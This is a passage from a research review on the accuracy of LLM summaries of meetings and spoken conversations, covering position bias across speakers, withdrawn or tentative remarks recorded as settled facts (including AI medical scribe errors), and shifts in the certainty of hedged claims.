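| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.41 | 3.31 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.82 | 2.04 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | 0.44 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | −2.76 | 3.14 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | −1.83 | 2.13 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

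The two Claude models favoured early speakers. Sonnet's reporting was weakest about two-thirds of the way through the debate and improved only slightly after that. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are much smaller, favoured the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle.

GPT-5 was the exception, with no clear evidence of a U-shape because its squared coefficient was not statistically significant. Its linear coefficient was significant, and it represented later speakers slightly worse than earlier ones. It also represented speakers better overall. GPT-5 represented a speaker in the middle of the debate nearly as well as Sonnet represented the first speaker.

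#### What changed the pattern

Telling the five models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the speaking-order pattern in any of them. With GPT-5, it lowered scores throughout the debate.

Hierarchical summarisation had more effect, but the effect depended on which of two versions was used. In both, the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. In the one-level version, it wrote the debate summary directly from these summaries. In the two-level version, it first combined the issues from all the speeches into one text, did the same for the positions, arguments and proposals, and then wrote the debate summary from those four texts.

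The two-level version made scores depend less on a speaker's position for every model. The one-level version helped GPT-5, made no significant difference to the Claude models, and made the problem worse for the two small models. With Phi-4, the fitted score was 0.55 for the last speaker and 0.08 for one in the middle. So for four of the five models, the benefit came from grouping the material by theme rather than from summarising each speech separately.

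A flatter curve also doesn't necessarily mean a better summary. Sonnet's scores rose for the middle speakers but fell for the first ones. Gemma 3's scores ended up about equal for all speakers, but were only around 0.1.

Speaking order mattered more than the other differences Cunningham and colleagues examined. Speakers of languages with less text online were represented less accurately. The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully, and so did Phi-4, though for Phi-4 this was measurable only with the hierarchical methods because its one-pass summaries left out too many speakers of every party.

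#### Whether speaking order is the cause

The researchers did not reorder the speeches, and parliaments do not choose speaking order at random. If the people who introduce a proposal speak first and the official responsible for it replies at the end, a fair summary might give them more space than the speakers in between.

The importance of what each speaker said can't fully explain the curves, because the five models summarised the same debates and their curves still differed. Two models favoured early speakers, two favoured late ones and one favoured neither much. The study is therefore good evidence that models differ in how they treat position, but it can't show how much of any one curve is bias.

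### Interviews, meetings and phone calls

The effect of position seems small in shorter interviews. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 interviews of at most 4,000 tokens each from MediaSum, a collection of NPR and CNN transcripts. They split each interview into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. GPT-3.5's summaries had an average similarity of 0.840 to the beginning, 0.823 to the middle and 0.820 to the end.

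Depending on the model, 4.0% to 6.1% of the interview summaries showed primacy bias, which the researchers defined as similarity to the beginning exceeding similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. They did not report how many summaries were closer to the middle by the same margin, so some of the apparent primacy bias may be ordinary variation. A broadcast interview also tends to open with the host introducing the subject, and a sensible summary will resemble that introduction. The models are now old, and three of the four were small.

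*PoSum-Bench* covers material closer to office meetings. Sun and colleagues assembled 2,773 conversations in English and French, including academic and council meetings, sales calls, chats and calls to the Paris transport authority. They summarised the conversations mainly with small open models, identified the sentences each summary skipped, and separately scored bias towards the start and bias towards the end. They found stronger position bias in short conversations than in long ones.

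That result is surprising if the cause is that models lose track of long inputs, but part of it may come from how the score is calculated. The formula takes a weighted average over the skipped sentences and then divides that average by the number of skipped sentences. Long meetings have more skipped sentences, which lowers their scores whatever the model does.

#### Answering questions about what someone said earlier

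Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Vox-Infinity*, tested recall instead of summaries. They asked seven models questions about spoken conversations and recorded how far back the evidence for each answer lay. Each model received the conversations once as audio and once as machine transcripts.

The first set consisted of phone-style service conversations of more than 20 turns, with questions about details such as phone numbers and train identifiers. Average accuracy was 71.3% with text and 42.6% with audio. In both forms, accuracy fell when the evidence was further back in the conversation. With audio, it fell from 43.4% when the evidence was less than two minutes back to 38.2% when it was four to eight minutes back. With text, the published figures for the seven models average 72.5% and 60.5%, a larger drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.3% to 66.1%.

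Accuracy fell most steeply on questions about a speaker's emotions. With audio, the average dropped from 46.3% when the evidence was nearest to 23.7% when it was more than eight minutes back. The best model at that distance, Qwen3.5-Plus, got 39.3% right.

Results on long monologues differed and do not support a general recency effect. With text, Qwen3-Omni scored about 85% however far back the evidence was, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on evidence more than eight minutes back (85.3%) than on evidence from the last two minutes (45.5%). The 45.5% figure is uncertain because few questions covered the last two minutes.

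All three sets are hard to interpret, partly because different questions were asked at different distances. Cheng and colleagues also measured distance from the earliest piece of evidence that an answer needed, so a question that needed several pieces would often count as distant, and might be harder just because it needed several. Someone who asks for a phone number has also told the model what to look for, whereas in a summary the model must first decide that Ben's remark about legal is worth reporting.

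### Tests that moved the content

*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) traced the wording of summaries back to the source text by matching word pairs and sentences. The bias towards certain positions in the source was stronger in the base versions of Llama 2 than in the versions tuned for chat, which suggested that the models had acquired it in their initial training.

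In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested whether position affects how accurately a summary reports its source, as well as how much of the source it covers. They matched each summary sentence to the source document that best supported it, so that a document wouldn't score badly just because the summary hardly mentioned it. On four of six collections, mostly of scientific papers and news, the models' faithfulness still followed a U shape, higher for the beginning and end of the source than for the middle.

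The researchers also reordered the documents. In one collection of scientific texts, GPT-4o's faithfulness was 67.6% with the most important documents first, 62.1% with them in the middle and 68.2% with them last. In a much longer collection, with 100 documents per summary, the corresponding scores were 62.7%, 66.5% and 84.6%, which suggests that the model concentrated on the end of very long inputs. The automated judges they tested were also sensitive to document order, so the exact differences are somewhat uncertain.

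Hierarchical merging made these summaries less faithful, whereas the two-level method represented speakers in the parliamentary debates more evenly. These results are compatible because Wan and colleagues measured the accuracy of what a summary included, while Cunningham and colleagues measured whether it represented each speaker at all. The parliamentary method also grouped material by theme, whereas hierarchical merging combined summaries of separate documents. A third approach, in which the model updated a running summary after each document, reported the first and last documents better than those between them. Meeting software that revises its notes as people talk could have the same problem.

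#### How much of the U shape was measurement error

Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, argue that researchers exaggerated the U shape by matching exact words between summaries and their sources. Good summaries paraphrase, so word matching can trace a sentence to the wrong part of the source. On one set of news summaries, human annotators had also chosen only 50% of the source sentences that word-pair matching picked out. They had chosen 78% of those picked out by a model that compared the meaning of each pair of sentences.

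With the better matching, most of the U-shaped pattern disappeared. Models drew more on the middle and later parts of the source than human summarisers did. In short chat conversations, the average position of the content used was 0.40 for human summaries and 0.43 to 0.45 for the five models, where 0 is the start of the conversation and 1 is the end.

Rahimi and colleagues then had the models summarise two texts joined together, in both orders. Within each text, the models almost always drew on the same places as before, but how much they took from a text often depended on whether it came first or second. With pairs of chats, Llama 3.2 used on average 3.41 sentences from a conversation when it came first and 2.58 when it came second, while Mistral's average rose from 2.43 to 3.02. These differences are about a quarter of what the summary took from that conversation, though the researchers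 call such effects modest.

Their criticism applies to the 2023 study more than to the parliamentary one, which did not rely on exact wording. In both newer studies, the direction of the effect depends on the model.

#### The same videos in every position

Xu and colleagues ran a better controlled test, though with short videos instead of speech. They gave nine models sets of two or four clips, each under two minutes, and asked for a separate summary of each clip. They rotated the order so that every clip appeared once in every position.

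With pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first video better (a directional bias of −15%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second better (+18%). With four such videos, both models' bias was about +2%. Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, so chance may explain some of these differences.

With four videos, the middle gap ranged from −5 to +3 points and was negative more often than positive. A model could also have a middle gap when its directional bias was nearly zero. On one set, InternVL3.5-14B had a directional bias of 0.07% and a middle gap of −2.65 points. The worked example shows the same pattern with a much larger gap.

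In one test with household videos, asking for longer summaries widened the gap from −2.3 points at two sentences per video to −4.2 at six. The models used more of the extra length on the first and last clips. Telling them to give each video equal attention did not reliably help either, as was also the case with the parliamentary debates.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the effect of position is fading. The researchers tested eight models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. In one task, they gave each model 20 documents and a question that only one document answered, and they moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.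 They asked 500 questions per language, so a gap of about two points could be due to chance. They cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the right document was in the middle.

Their other task was multiple choice. When the correct answer was always placed at the same letter, the smallest model's accuracy changed by as much as 57 points depending on the letter. The gap was smaller for larger models, and asking a model to reason before answering usually reduced it. In one setting, however, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points without examples and 8.1 with five worked examples that included reasoning.

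Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to the effect of position. They examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode on. In about two-thirds of them, the reasoning had helped the model reconcile conflicting documents or recognise the relevant one. Most models still did somewhat better when the relevant document was at the beginning or end, and DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points.

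GPT-5's nearly flat curve in the parliamentary debates fits this trend. But neither the multiple-choice task nor the document task is much like summarising a meeting. A multiple-choice question has four short options. The document task is closer because its input is longer, but the question still tells the model what to find, and the other 19 documents are irrelevant. Reasoning helps there because the model can check each document against the question.

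A request to summarise Ana and Ben's meeting doesn't point the model to a specific fact, as the question "has legal signed off?" does. The model must decide how much legal matters compared with the price, the date and staffing, and has a limited number of words to cover them. It could leave out Ben's remark even if it would have answered the question correctly. There is also some reason to doubt that more reasoning would help, since a larger reasoning budget barely changed how many facts the model reported in Li and Shi's experiment with exhaustive reviews. They did not break that result down by position, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes coverage more even.

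A better test would put the same remark in different places in a real transcript. Researchers have mostly moved self-contained documents or videos, because talk is difficult to rearrange. For example, "actually no, the 19th" wouldn't make sense at the start of a meeting, before anyone had mentioned the date it corrects. But "legal hasn't signed off" makes sense almost anywhere. Someone could insert it at a different point in each of ten copies of a transcript, have a current model summarise each copy many times, and count how often the summaries mention legal. None of these studies ran that test.

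## Plans, options and withdrawn remarks recorded as facts

The invented summary wrongly gives the launch date as the 12th. Ben's full remark was "the 12th, actually no, the 19th", so a colleague who searched the transcript for "the 12th" would find it beside his name, even though he immediately corrected it.

"The 12th" is a superseded statement, one that a later remark corrects, withdraws or replaces. A related error is hardening, which means recording a plan, an option or a tentative remark as done or settled. If Ana had suggested a press event and nobody had responded, the summary line "The team will hold a press event" would harden her suggestion. Both errors can occur together, as when a clinical note records that a patient received a treatment that was proposed and then withdrawn.

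### Differences from invention and recency bias

A summary can change the status of a statement without inventing anything, for example by reporting a proposal as agreed or a withdrawn remark as current. A check that only looks for matching words would miss the change, because the statement does appear in the transcript. *Aleena* (2026) describes an assistant for research software teams whose prompt tells the model not to "invent facts that are not present in the meeting text". A model could follow that instruction and still report a withdrawn date as current.

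Ben corrects the launch date from the 12th to the 19th, so a model that favours recent remarks would get it right, but only by luck. Suppose the chair later asks why the draft invitation has the 12th on it, and Ben promises to fix it. The launch is still on the 19th, but the most recent date in the transcript is now the 12th, so the same model would get it wrong. A model that gave every remark equal weight would also get it wrong, because the 12th now appears in the transcript twice and the 19th only once.

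How firmly someone states a requirement is also an unreliable guide to whether it still holds. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge the use of personal information in conversations, includes a user who insists that a college course must be fully online because of unpredictable working hours. After an unrelated task, the user mentions being free most mornings and early afternoons. The benchmark treats this later remark as superseding the online-only condition, even though the user stated the condition more forcefully.

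### Working out what stands

A correct reading takes four steps:

1. Identify what the speaker put forward, and whether it was a proposal, a plan, a question, a warning or a report of something already done.
2. Find any reply or correction, which may come in the next breath or half an hour later.
3. Decide which version stands, if any.
4. Record what remains open, including proposals that nobody accepted or rejected.

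In Ben's case, the first step finds a launch date, the second finds his correction, and the third leaves the 19th as the settled date. The table applies the definitions to five sentences that a summary might contain.

| Summary sentence | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Launch is on the 12th. | Wrong: reports a superseded statement as current |
| Launch is on the 12th or the 19th. | Wrong: treats the withdrawn date as an option |
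| Launch has moved from the 12th to the 19th. | Unsupported: Ben may simply have misspoken, in which case nobody postponed anything |
| The team agreed to launch on the 19th. | Hardening: turns one person's statement into a group decision |
| Launch is on the 19th, according to Ben. | Correct |

Ben's correction is easy to recognise because "actually no" marks it. *SpokenUS* (2026), a program that imitates people talking to a booking assistant, inserts similar corrections, such as "Friday- no, Saturday". But one of its patterns, "7pm... 8pm", has no marker, so in a transcript it could also be a range or a pair of options.

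A correction can also be tentative. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) includes this example in its annotation rules: "Take that left— actually, maybe right turn." The speaker withdraws the left turn without committing to a right turn. A summary that recorded a definite right turn would correctly leave out the withdrawn instruction but present the tentative one as settled.

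### Four groups of errors in AI scribes' notes

*One note in three*, the census of three commercial AI scribes, found four groups of errors that fit this pattern. For each group, the table gives an example, the number of findings that passed the census's checks, and the number of consultations they came from.

| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded | Findings | Consultations |
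|---|---|---|---|
| The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) with reception | ECG performed in clinic that day | 32 | 11 |
| The clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics | Two prescriptions issued | 14 | 4 |
| The patient described symptoms by telephone | Findings from a physical examination | 42 | 10 |
| The clinician proposed a thumb splint and withdrew it in the next breath | Splint applied | 11 | 1 |

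The planned tests and the antibiotics are clear examples of hardening. In the census, 44 of these 46 findings were graded critical, meaning the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. A colleague who reads that a patient has had an ECG may not check whether anyone booked it. All three products made errors of this kind.

The telephone group is closer to invention, because nobody had examined the patient or planned to do so during the call. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. The census therefore classes this group as added content, not as hardening. But the content often had a source in the call, because the notes presented the patient's history as findings the clinician had observed.

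The splint case combines both errors. The clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that keeps the thumb still), then corrected this with "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One product's note had "Thumb spica applied". The researchers could not place this error in any published classification of scribe errors. The clinician did mention the splint, so it wasn't invented. The note also treats a withdrawn remark as the final decision, which they argue is different from simply missing the "not".

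Other cases are harder to classify. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit. The census classifies this as fabrication, but it could equally be hardening, since the note recorded a question about advice as advice given.

#### How far the counts go

The census searched each note twelve times and counted a mistake again whenever another search found it, so several findings can refer to the same error. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, the 42 telephone findings came to about 13 errors and the 11 splint findings to about two. The splint findings all come from one consultation, so they show that two products can make this mistake but not how often scribes make it. The researchers could not calculate a rate for the telephone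 group either, because they had no reliable record of which other consultations took place remotely.

The census may also undercount hardening. One of the twelve searches looked specifically for plans and possibilities written as done or definite. The reviewing models confirmed only 25 of its 552 candidates (4.5%), the lowest share of any category, so at least 21 of the 46 hardening findings came from other searches. The models were told to reject any finding if there was a defensible reason to, and how firm a plan was is often debatable.

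In one candidate rejected under this standard, a clinician had explained a warning sign of meningitis, a rash that does not fade under pressure, and the note recorded the patient as having such a rash. Elsewhere the patient's rash was documented as one that does fade. The reviewing models unanimously rejected the finding, but an independent clinician who did not know their verdict judged it a genuine and critical error.

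### Whether meeting evaluations test for this

Recording a tentative plan or option as a fact matters most in the decisions and action items of a meeting summary, because people act on them. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) tested a system that turns transcripts of software design meetings into formal decision records. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted candidate decisions, criticised and revised its own list, then wrote up each decision with background from other sources. The transcripts came from four teams of students and one team of senior researchers.

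Senior software architects listed 23 decisions in the five transcripts, and the system's 17 records covered about 18 of them. But the system sometimes recorded tentative discussion as an accepted decision. One participant pointed out that their team had only raised a Python script as a possibility. The system also recorded Amazon's Lambda service as a rejected alternative when a team had discussed it only tentatively. The extraction prompt asked for rejected alternatives, which may have encouraged this error.

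da Silva and Gama do not report how many records had the wrong status, so their study establishes the problem but not its frequency. The self-criticism step looked for overlapping, fragmented, missing, irrelevant and duplicate decisions. None of these categories covers whether the team had accepted the decision. The participants agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings, but they were rating records of their own projects and may have relied on what they already knew.

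Other evaluations score the extracted items without separating reversals or proposals that nobody accepted. Porada and colleagues checked who owned each action item and had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how completely and concretely each item's description captured the commitment. Working from audio alone, the two model combinations averaged about 3.5. A low average could reflect vague descriptions, missing details or tasks that nobody had agreed to do.

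Generating each artificial meeting from a known list of decisions and tasks could allow a more direct test of whether summaries record proposals as facts. Researchers could produce four versions of the same meeting, in which a proposal is accepted, rejected, ignored or withdrawn. A reliable summary would give the proposal a different status in each version.

Tests of medical order extraction come closer to measuring whether systems recognise the status of a remark. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which research teams extracted orders for drugs, tests and follow-up visits from 100 consultations. The rules exclude earlier prescriptions that the doctor does not explicitly renew. In the paper's example, the doctor suggests that the patient continue with omeprazole, and the correct answer leaves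 it out. Many people would read that remark as a renewal, so the answer key depends on a judgement about what counts as a new order.

The best team achieved a match score of 81.8%, a measure that penalises both missed and extra orders. Corbeil and colleagues mention that the conversations contain revisions, but they don't score those separately. They pair each extracted order with a correct one by the words their descriptions share. If a doctor changed a dose from 40 to 20 milligrams, an extracted order for 40 could still count as a match, though its separate description score would be slightly lower.

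*Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 223 artificial nurse dictations, with instructions to include hesitations and self-corrections ("live revisions of words"). The same model then scored 88.3% at extracting the clinical observations. The paper gives no separate score for the revised values, and the dictations averaged only 185 tokens.

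*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) uses 83 of its 452 recorded conversations to test whether a voice assistant can follow a speaker who edits a request aloud. These conversations last three to eight turns, and the speaker addresses the assistant directly. In a long meeting, the correction may come much later and from someone else.

Models do better when people in a meeting announce decisions formally. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a model with research assistants on city council meetings and found that the model accurately classified whether the council had voted on an issue. When the model detected an issue, its vote tallies were also highly accurate. A council vote includes a motion and a count, whereas people in an office meeting may settle something by saying "fine, let's do that", or may seem to have settled it when everyone stops talking.

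### Giving unsettled proposals a place in the record

A prompt can encourage a model to record tentative remarks as decisions or facts. In a prompt for writing meeting-style summaries of Wikipedia articles, Kirstein and colleagues told the model to "Frame points as decisions or facts" and gave "It was agreed..." as an example phrase. They did not test how this wording affects summaries of real meetings. If a meeting reached no agreement, a model following the instruction could record one anyway.

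*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) defines decisions more strictly, as "Final choices or agreements reached". The model also gives a certainty score, but that score describes its confidence in its own assessment. A model could be 95% confident that a proposal is important when the group is far from accepting it.

The categories available to the model also affect how it records remarks. *Aleena* has separate lists for decisions, action items, risks and open questions, and allows any of them to be empty. An unanswered proposal can go under open questions, but there is no list for withdrawn proposals.

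*Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study of Antarctic Treaty meetings, uses a fuller set of labels. Its models used passages from the official written reports to classify working papers as adopted, endorsed, noted, referred elsewhere, deferred, not agreed on, or withdrawn by their sponsors. The study separates action by the whole meeting from support by individual countries, so one delegation's approval does not count as adoption. A last label covers outcomes that are unclear or absent from the report.

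For Ana and Ben's meeting, a shorter set of labels would be enough: agreed, proposed, withdrawn, open and unclear. Da Silva and Gama recommend showing users the status of each decision so they can correct it before it enters the official record. Linking each label to the supporting passage in the transcript would help, as long as the passage includes any reply. A passage that ended at "the 12th" would appear to confirm the wrong date.

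## What happens to hedged claims

In the invented meeting, Ana says the price quote was "I think around forty thousand, don't hold me to that", and the summary gives it as 40,000. The number matches, but the summary leaves out Ana's doubt, so a colleague could enter her guess in the budget as a firm price.

A hedge is wording that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim. Certainty distortion occurs when a model rewrites a claim so that it sounds more or less certain than the original, such as changing "the venue might be free" to "the venue is free". Hardening occurs when a model rewrites a suggestion as a completed action, such as changing "we could book the venue" to "the team has booked the venue".

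### What hedges are for

Hedges do several jobs, and a good summary treats them differently. The remarks in this table are invented.

| What the hedge does | Remark | Summary that keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Marks doubt | "The printer might be late." | The printer may be late. |
| Marks an approximation | "There'll be around sixty guests." | About 60 guests will come. |
| Attributes a claim | "According to the supplier, it's in stock." | The supplier says it is in stock. |
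| Softens a remark out of politeness | "I think we should perhaps move on." | The chair moved to the next item. |

Ana's remark about the quote combines two of these. "Around" shows that the figure is inexact, while "I think" and "don't hold me to that" show that she doubts it is even roughly right. A summary can easily keep one and lose the other. "The quote was about 40,000" keeps the approximation but loses her doubt, so it sounds like a known price that somebody rounded.

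"I think" is especially hard to interpret. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, describe it as highly dependent on context. Suppose Ana says "I think that invoice is from last year". She may be unsure if she is speaking from memory, but if she has the invoice in front of her, she is probably correcting a colleague politely. The transcript would be the same in both cases. The summary "Ana thinks the invoice is from last year" would suit the first case but understate her correction in the second.

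A summary can therefore copy every hedge and still misrepresent how certain the speaker was. It can also convey that certainty without copying the hedges. "About 40,000, unconfirmed" keeps Ana's meaning but uses hardly any of her words. When the context doesn't show whether a speaker was doubtful or just polite, quoting the remark is safer than interpreting it.

People also disagree about how much doubt a hedge conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to read hedged answers written by a language model. For each answer, readers gave the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to assign to being right. In English, these ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain answers as more confident than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the most certain answers as less confident.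 The model wrote the answers separately in each language, so wording may explain some of these differences. Even so, a summary that translates a meeting could keep every hedge and still change how sure people sound.

### How to measure a change in certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, though for written sentences rather than speech. Five models rewrote 397 findings from research papers, once as a paraphrase and once as a sentence for the *New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. Half of the X-ray sentences expressed uncertainty.

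The researchers define the change in certainty for one rewrite, and then the share of rewrites that changed:

- **Difference (δ)** = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the original
- **Distortion rate** = rewrites where δ is not zero ÷ all rewrites
- **Upward rate** = rewrites where δ is above zero ÷ all rewrites
- **Downward rate** = rewrites where δ is below zero ÷ all rewrites

The upward and downward rates add up to the distortion rate.

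Each text in principle has a certainty between 0 and 1, but Belem and colleagues could not score single texts reliably. One existing classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. They labelled the texts A and B without indicating which was the original, and the judge chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 (the original is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

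Judges can favour a text because of its position in the pair, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed. If both answers favoured the same text but one was stronger, they used the weaker answer. If the answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

Five invented sentences show how the calculation works.

| Original | Rewrite | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| I think the room holds eighty. | The room holds eighty. | +1 |
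| Launch is on the 19th. | The launch is on the 19th. | 0 |
| The caterer has confirmed. | The caterer seems to have confirmed. | −1 |
| The printer might be late. | The printer will definitely be late. | +2 |
| We may need a second van. | We might need a second van. | 0 |

Three of the five rewrites changed the certainty, so the distortion rate is 60%. Two made the claim more certain (40%) and one made it less certain (20%). The average shift of +0.4 is a poor substitute for these rates because increases and decreases partly cancel out. But the rates count a slight shift the same as a clear one. If only clear shifts counted, the distortion rate would be 20%.

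#### Whether people agree with the judge

To check the judge, the researchers asked 129 people to make the same kind of comparison on 240 pairs of texts. The people often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's ratings. The judge therefore predicts how a group will read a sentence better than a typical person does, although the low agreement means that the group has no firm shared reading.

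The researchers also tested an earlier version of the judge's prompt on sentences they had deliberately altered. The judge identified 99 of 100 sentences made less certain and 91 of 100 made more certain. However, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, and in nine of those it rated the rewrite as more certain. Some of the distortion in the main results may therefore come from the judge's errors.

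The comparison can be hard, as one X-ray sentence shows. In the original, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", while in the rewrite it "is difficult to determine" whether there was fluid. The judge scored this as +2, the maximum shift. The rewrite does sound more certain that the scan cannot settle the question, but it would leave a patient just as unsure about the fluid.

### How often models change certainty

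The table shows the distortion rate for each task. The last two columns show how many times a model raised certainty for every time it lowered it, averaged over the two tasks for each kind of source.

| Model | Findings: paraphrase | Findings: news | X-rays: paraphrase | X-rays: simplified | Rises per fall: findings | Rises per fall: X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
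| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one paraphrase of an X-ray sentence, a heart that "appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size". Another paraphrase kept a hedge but still raised the certainty, changing a finding "concerning for pneumonia" to one "indicating a strong likelihood" of it.

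Most of the shifts in certainty in news rewriting were slight. When the researchers counted only the shifts that the judge called clear, the rates fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In news rewriting, the share of rewrites that changed a claim's certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher for the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for the nano version. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it in news rewrites (31.0% vs. 15.1%), but raised it more often than it lowered it when paraphrasing X-ray sentences (16.2% vs. 2.8%).

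#### Shortening explains only part of it

A model that shortens a sentence may drop its hedges, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But several models also raised certainty in about 45–55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. Some rewrites replaced cautious scientific wording with the style of a news story. For instance, "These studies provide evidence that" became "Scientists have discovered that".

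A request for a short meeting summary could therefore cause a model to omit hedges, but allowing a longer one would not necessarily preserve them. Meeting minutes usually consist of plain statements, and a model that imitates that style may write "The quote is 40,000" even when it has room to include Ana's doubt.

#### How people compare

People overstate claims too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that media reports overstated around 30% of scientific findings. Fox and colleagues found in their audit that clinicians' own notes present some tentative remarks as definite.

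Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings. The judge flagged a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3–75.3% for the models. This suggests that models are not just reproducing the average human rate, but the comparison isn't controlled. Journalists may have drawn on the rest of a paper or on interviews, whereas the models were given one sentence to rewrite. The two human figures also measure different things, since the 30% covers only inflated claims and the 23.9% includes claims that became less certain.

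#### Longer texts

The researchers then tested 500 whole abstracts and 800 full findings sections from X-ray reports. One task was to summarise an abstract in one sentence, which is closer to summarising a meeting. The judge first matched claims in the source with claims in the output, then compared their certainty.

Across the tasks on abstracts, models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of matched claims, and they raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. For X-ray reports, the rate of change was only 2% to 5%. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against independent human ratings. It also leaves out claims that a model dropped, so a summary that omitted Ana's quote would show no certainty distortion for it.

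### What repeated rewriting does

Software that summarises a long meeting in chunks may rewrite the same remark several times. Belem and colleagues tested something similar by having each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in all. They compared every version with the original sentence.

Most of the distortion in research findings appeared in the first paraphrase, while distortion in X-ray sentences kept growing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed in any of the models. In one chain, a possibility became a finding through steps small enough to pass as fair paraphrases: "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

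The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 hedging words per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the research findings, so the models had more hedges to weaken in the X-ray sentences. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason for the difference but did not test it. If they are right, heavily hedged talk could be at similar risk. Ana's remark might become "Ana thought the quote was about 40,000" in the summary of one chunk, "the quote was about 40,000" after the first merge, and "the quote was 40,000" after the next.

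### Whether instructions help

The researchers also tried adding three instructions to the prompts for research findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news sentences.

With only the first two instructions, models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Adding the third, which was about certainty, made the two errors about equally common. Even so, any one summary may be unreliable. For example, a summary could present Ana's guess as firm and make the confirmed launch date sound doubtful.

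Making the models always choose the most probable next word increased distortion, mostly by raising certainty. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change the certainty, but they have not tested this.

### Evidence from spoken videos

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) provides direct evidence from speech. The study used 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. One of the researchers had labelled 64 as fake (false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers) and 10 as real (medically valid). Whisper transcribed the videos, and a Gemini model corrected errors in the transcripts.

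A language model then judged whether each video was real or fake, using its title, its description and one of four versions of the transcript. These were the full transcript, a summary by Qwen2-7B (a small model from 2024), passages that a search system had retrieved, and sentences that a model had selected as medically relevant, with some surrounding context.

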